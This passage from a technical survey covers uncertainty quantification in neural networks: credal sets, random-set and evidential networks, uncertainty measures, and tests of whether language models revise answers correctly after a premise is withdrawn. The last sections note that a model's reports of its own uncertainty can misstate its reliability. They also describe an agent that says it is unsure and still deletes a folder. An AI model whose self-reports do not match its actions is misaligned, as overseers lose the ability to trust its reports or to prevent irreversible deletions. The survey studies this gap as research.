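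The width of the interval depends on how much the networks disagree. If all five learned from the same broken access log, they would probably agree, and the interval would be narrow and wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports a related concern that supposedly independent members of large models can behave like far fewer members.

A network can also output the ends of the interval directly. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes interval neural networks that do this and quantify uncertainty about as well as ordinary ensembles, with less computation. Credal Bayesian networks need more computation. They sample one prediction from each of several Bayesian networks and form the set of all weighted averages of those predictions, as *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) explains.

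The imprecision can also come from the training labels. Suppose 50 people label a blurry photo, and 35 say "cat" and 15 say "dog". Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, turn these votes into a credal label, the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. The other 0.3 can go to any class, so the label doesn't record that the other 15 people all said "dog". Their network has two output layers. One learns to do well under the least favorable distribution in each label, and the other under the most favorable. The network's prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures its uncertainty.

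Wang and Chau prove a bound on the error of the averaged prediction, assuming that every credal label contains the true distribution. In the example, this assumption fails if people in general would say "cat" only 65 percent of the time.

### From masses to a decision

In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that outputs a belief function over sets of classes. With 100 classes there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so they kept the single classes and added a limited number of larger sets, such as 200. They chose sets of easily confused classes by checking which classes overlapped most when a standard network grouped the training images.

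Suppose such a network classifies a folder and outputs beliefs of 0.5 in "temporary files", 0 in "backups", 0.1 in "legal records" and 0.9 in "temporary files or backups". The last belief exceeds the sum of the beliefs in "temporary files" and "backups" by 0.4, so the set "temporary files or backups" has a mass of 0.4.

| Contents | Belief | Betting probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
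| Backups | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Legal records | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The network's answer is "temporary files", which has the highest of Smets's betting probabilities. Its uncertainty is the gap between the belief and plausibility of that answer, or 0.4. The agent's action depends on its decision rule. Suppose deleting a useless folder is worth 10 and deleting a needed one is worth −20. An agent that uses the betting probabilities calculates an expected value of 1 for deletion and deletes the folder. A maximin agent calculates a lower expectation of −5 and leaves the folder alone. A third system might send every case with a gap above 0.3 to a person.

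The 0.4 may not measure ignorance. During training, the target is 1 for every set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. The loss is lowest when each output equals the probability that the correct class is in that set. The probability for a set is the sum of the probabilities of its classes, so a perfectly trained network would put no mass on sets of two or more classes. The mass in the example exists only because the network's outputs don't add up in this way.

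It therefore takes experiments to find out whether this mismatch grows on unfamiliar inputs. Manchingal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The average gap was 0.007 on new photos of the same kind and 0.26 on photos of house numbers. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap was 0.24 on familiar images and 0.27 on images from outside those classes, a difference too small to be much use as a warning.

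### Accuracy, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

The next table gives their main results in percent. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The detection score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | Detecting house numbers | ImageNet accuracy | Detecting images outside ImageNet's classes |
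|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5 | 4.84 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 60.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 92.7 | 4.82 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 55.4 |
| Bayesian, Laplace bridge | 90.0 | 5.85 | 88.1 | 72.5 | 41.1 |
| Bayesian, function space | 80.3 | 5.21 | 80.6 | 62.6 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary network | 92.1 | 6.69 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 54.3 |

The random-set network beats the ensemble, a strong baseline, by about one point on most of these measures while using one network instead of five. This is decent evidence that it improves on ensembles. The experiment is poor evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because the Bayesian baselines look weaker than they should. Both were less accurate than an ordinary network, and Manchingal and colleagues gave every method the same training schedule instead of tuning each one. They say this was fairer, and that results may differ from those in the original papers.

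Wang and Chau compared their classifier with ensembles and several other methods. In the next table, the selective score is the accuracy on the images that remain after the network rejects the most uncertain ones, averaged over different rejection rates. Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian network by randomly switching off parts of an ordinary one. An evidential network outputs a number for each class, which is treated as a count of relevant examples.

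| Method | Human labels: accuracy | Calibration error | Selective score | Teacher labels: accuracy | Calibration error | Selective score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal labels | 87.0 | 2.9 | 97.1 | 77.2 | 10.6 | 90.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 87.0 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 72.7 | 29.9 | 86.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.6 | 0.9 | 96.6 | 71.1 | 28.2 | 83.2 |
| Bayesian, Laplace bridge | 87.0 | 6.6 | 95.9 | 73.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
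| Evidential network | 85.0 | 9.5 | 96.7 | 33.1 | 23.3 | 65.8 |

On the human labels, which are about 50 opinions on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos, the credal method and the ensemble are nearly tied. On the teacher labels, which are another network's predictions for the 100-class CIFAR-100, the credal method is far ahead. Part of that lead probably comes from the labels, because Wang and Chau deliberately softened the teacher's predictions. A network that copies softened labels will be underconfident, but the credal method treats them only as lower bounds. In a third test, which mixed a little uniform noise into correct CIFAR-100 labels, the ensemble was more accurate (80.3 percent against 79.3) but had a higher calibration error (9.1 percent against 2.7).

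### Measuring the uncertainty in a credal set

To decide which cases to refer to a person, a system needs to rank credal sets by how uncertain they are, and researchers disagree about how to do this. A common measure subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. For two outcomes, entropy runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for an even split, so a probability interval of 0 to 0.5 scores 1, the same as an interval of 0 to 1. An interval of 0 to 0.2 scores 0.72, while the equally wide interval of 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.03.

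The generalized Hartley measure multiplies the mass on each set by the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes in it and adds the results. The folder prediction scores 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4. The calculation covers every possible set of outcomes, so it is impractical when there are many classes. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) proposes half the largest distance between any two distributions in the credal set, which is 0.2 for the folder.

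All three uncertainty measures were tested on 59 datasets with up to ten classes, by rejecting the most uncertain cases and measuring accuracy on the rest. The average scores were 87.1 for Hartley, 86.8 for distance and 79.5 for the entropy difference. Hartley took an average of 8.7 seconds per dataset, and distance took 0.004 seconds.

The distance measure is a good practical choice, but it has two drawbacks. If the 0.4 had been on all three kinds of folder instead of two, the Hartley score would have risen to 0.63, but the distance would have stayed the same. The distance also depends on the most extreme distributions, so one badly calibrated ensemble member can distort it, as González-García and colleagues acknowledge.

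The choice of measure can matter more than whether the agent uses a credal set. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) represented the same networks' predictions both as a credal set and as a distribution that gives each prediction equal weight. The networks included ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks. The next table shows how well four of the six combinations distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 photos.

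| Representation | Measure | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Generalized Hartley | 83.0 |
| Credal set | Entropy difference | 78.0 |
| Distribution | Distance from a central prediction | 81.7 |
| Distribution | Mutual information, based on entropy | 76.6 |

Changing the measure made a difference of about five points, while changing the representation, with the best measure for each, made a difference of 1.3 points. When Wang and colleagues tested rejecting uncertain cases, the gaps were smaller still, and the distribution did slightly better. They conclude that neither representation is better in general. Because both representations came from the same predictions, this is the cleanest evidence on whether credal sets themselves help a classifier. It doesn't cover random-set or evidential networks, whose outputs can't easily be derived from those predictions.

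### Do evidential networks measure ignorance?

An evidential network's counts define a distribution over distributions, as in the hierarchical models discussed earlier, and smaller counts mean more uncertainty. The method needs only one network and one forward pass, which makes it attractive for an agent that has to act quickly.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that the counts don't reflect how much data the network has seen. For a wide class of these methods, the training loss is lowest when

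count for a class = prior count + (true probability of the class) / λ,

where λ is a setting that the designer chooses. Suppose a folder of some kind is useless with probability 0.9, the prior counts are 1 and λ is 0.01. The ideal counts are then 91 and 11, whether the network learned from a thousand folders or a million. If λ is 1, they are 1.9 and 1.1, and the network gives "useless" a probability of only 0.63. When Shen and colleagues trained real networks on more and more data, accuracy rose but the reported uncertainty hardly changed.

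An evidential network therefore can't distinguish an audit from a guess, so it fails the first of the five tests for a theory of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion, that these measures of uncertainty are relative and not absolute. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) cites a proof that no loss function can reward such a network for reporting its ignorance faithfully. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's theorem about scoring imprecise forecasts raised a similar difficulty.

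Yet evidential networks are often good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that training pushes the total count up on familiar data, much as an existing type of detector does. They propose training several networks on different random samples of the data, then training one network to imitate the spread of their predictions. The resulting network's uncertainty does fall with more data, and it detected unfamiliar images better than the standard evidential methods, but training takes longer.

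Defenders have replied in several ways. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) accepts that the uncertainty never reaches zero and reinterprets it as something other than uncertainty about the network's parameters. Tang (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, traces excessive counts to a penalty that applies only to the wrong classes, and derives a loss that limits them. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) reports better calibration in practice from a more flexible family of distributions. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) keeps the method but treats its output as a useful heuristic, which seems right for now. A designer could use the counts to rank inputs for human review, but shouldn't read a high count as proof that the network has seen much evidence.

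### Belief functions over words

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) extends random-set networks to language models. At each step, the model predicts a belief function over possible next tokens, converts it into masses and then into a single probability distribution, and draws the next token from that distribution. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) develops the same idea. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies credal sets to language models.

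A belief function over tokens represents uncertainty about the next word, which can differ from uncertainty about the world. A model could be uncertain whether the next word should be "unused" or "unneeded" without being uncertain about the folder. It could also be certain of every word in a false sentence. Once the model has drawn a token, the text no longer shows how much of the token's probability came from uncommitted mass. That information can affect an agent's behavior only if another part of the system reads the masses and acts on them.

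### When a reason disappears but the conclusion should stay

Another approach ignores the model's internal numbers and tests whether its answers change as a coherent agent's would. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose whichever candidate has priority, or otherwise the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. They then withdrew the statement that B had priority. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer should change.

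In AGM's terms, this is a contraction, which should keep any conclusions that have other support. Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Results for models that wrote out brief reasoning are in parentheses.

| Task | Before withdrawal | After: answer should stay | After: answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
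| Choosing a candidate | 100 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| Tracking facts over time (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

In the candidate task, the models had all the information they needed and had just answered correctly, yet more than half the time they abandoned an answer that was still right. In some of the written reasoning, after B lost priority, a model would exclude B altogether and compare only the other two candidates. An agent that made the same mistake could be dangerous. For example, it might be leaving a folder alone both because an employee complained and because the folder holds legal records. If the employee retracted the complaint, the agent might delete the folder despite the legal records.

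Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points on cases where the answer should stay the same. Further training on a task raised this accuracy by 31 to 53 points on that task. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the others by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have mostly learned that task and not the general principle. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning could help. For example, a separate program could store an agent's beliefs as ranks and carry out contractions exactly, though the language model would still have to translate each message into the right input.

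### What a model reports and what it does

Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. On both logic tasks, the models reported less need to recheck when the answer should stay the same, even though they made more mistakes in those cases. Such a model's reports would therefore be a poor basis for letting it decide when to recheck its evidence.

An agent can likewise write that it is unsure whether anybody needs a folder and then delete it. The same network produces both the statement and the deletion, and the statement is not guaranteed to constrain the deletion. A rule in the surrounding software could directly block deletions when a measured interval is too wide, but the rule would be only as reliable as the interval.

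The experiments with credal, random-set and evidential networks described here all used classifiers, and Park and colleagues tested question answering. Rejecting uncertain images resembles deferring to a human, but a classifier has no plan that the human might interrupt and gains nothing by avoiding the question. The infra-Bayesian learner in the trap bandit acted on imprecise beliefs, but in a tiny problem with hypotheses its designers supplied. A 2026 benchmark called STALE, which Park and colleagues cite, comes closer to the agents people now use. It tests whether language-model agents recognize when later observations have made a stored memory out of date, and whether they act accordingly.
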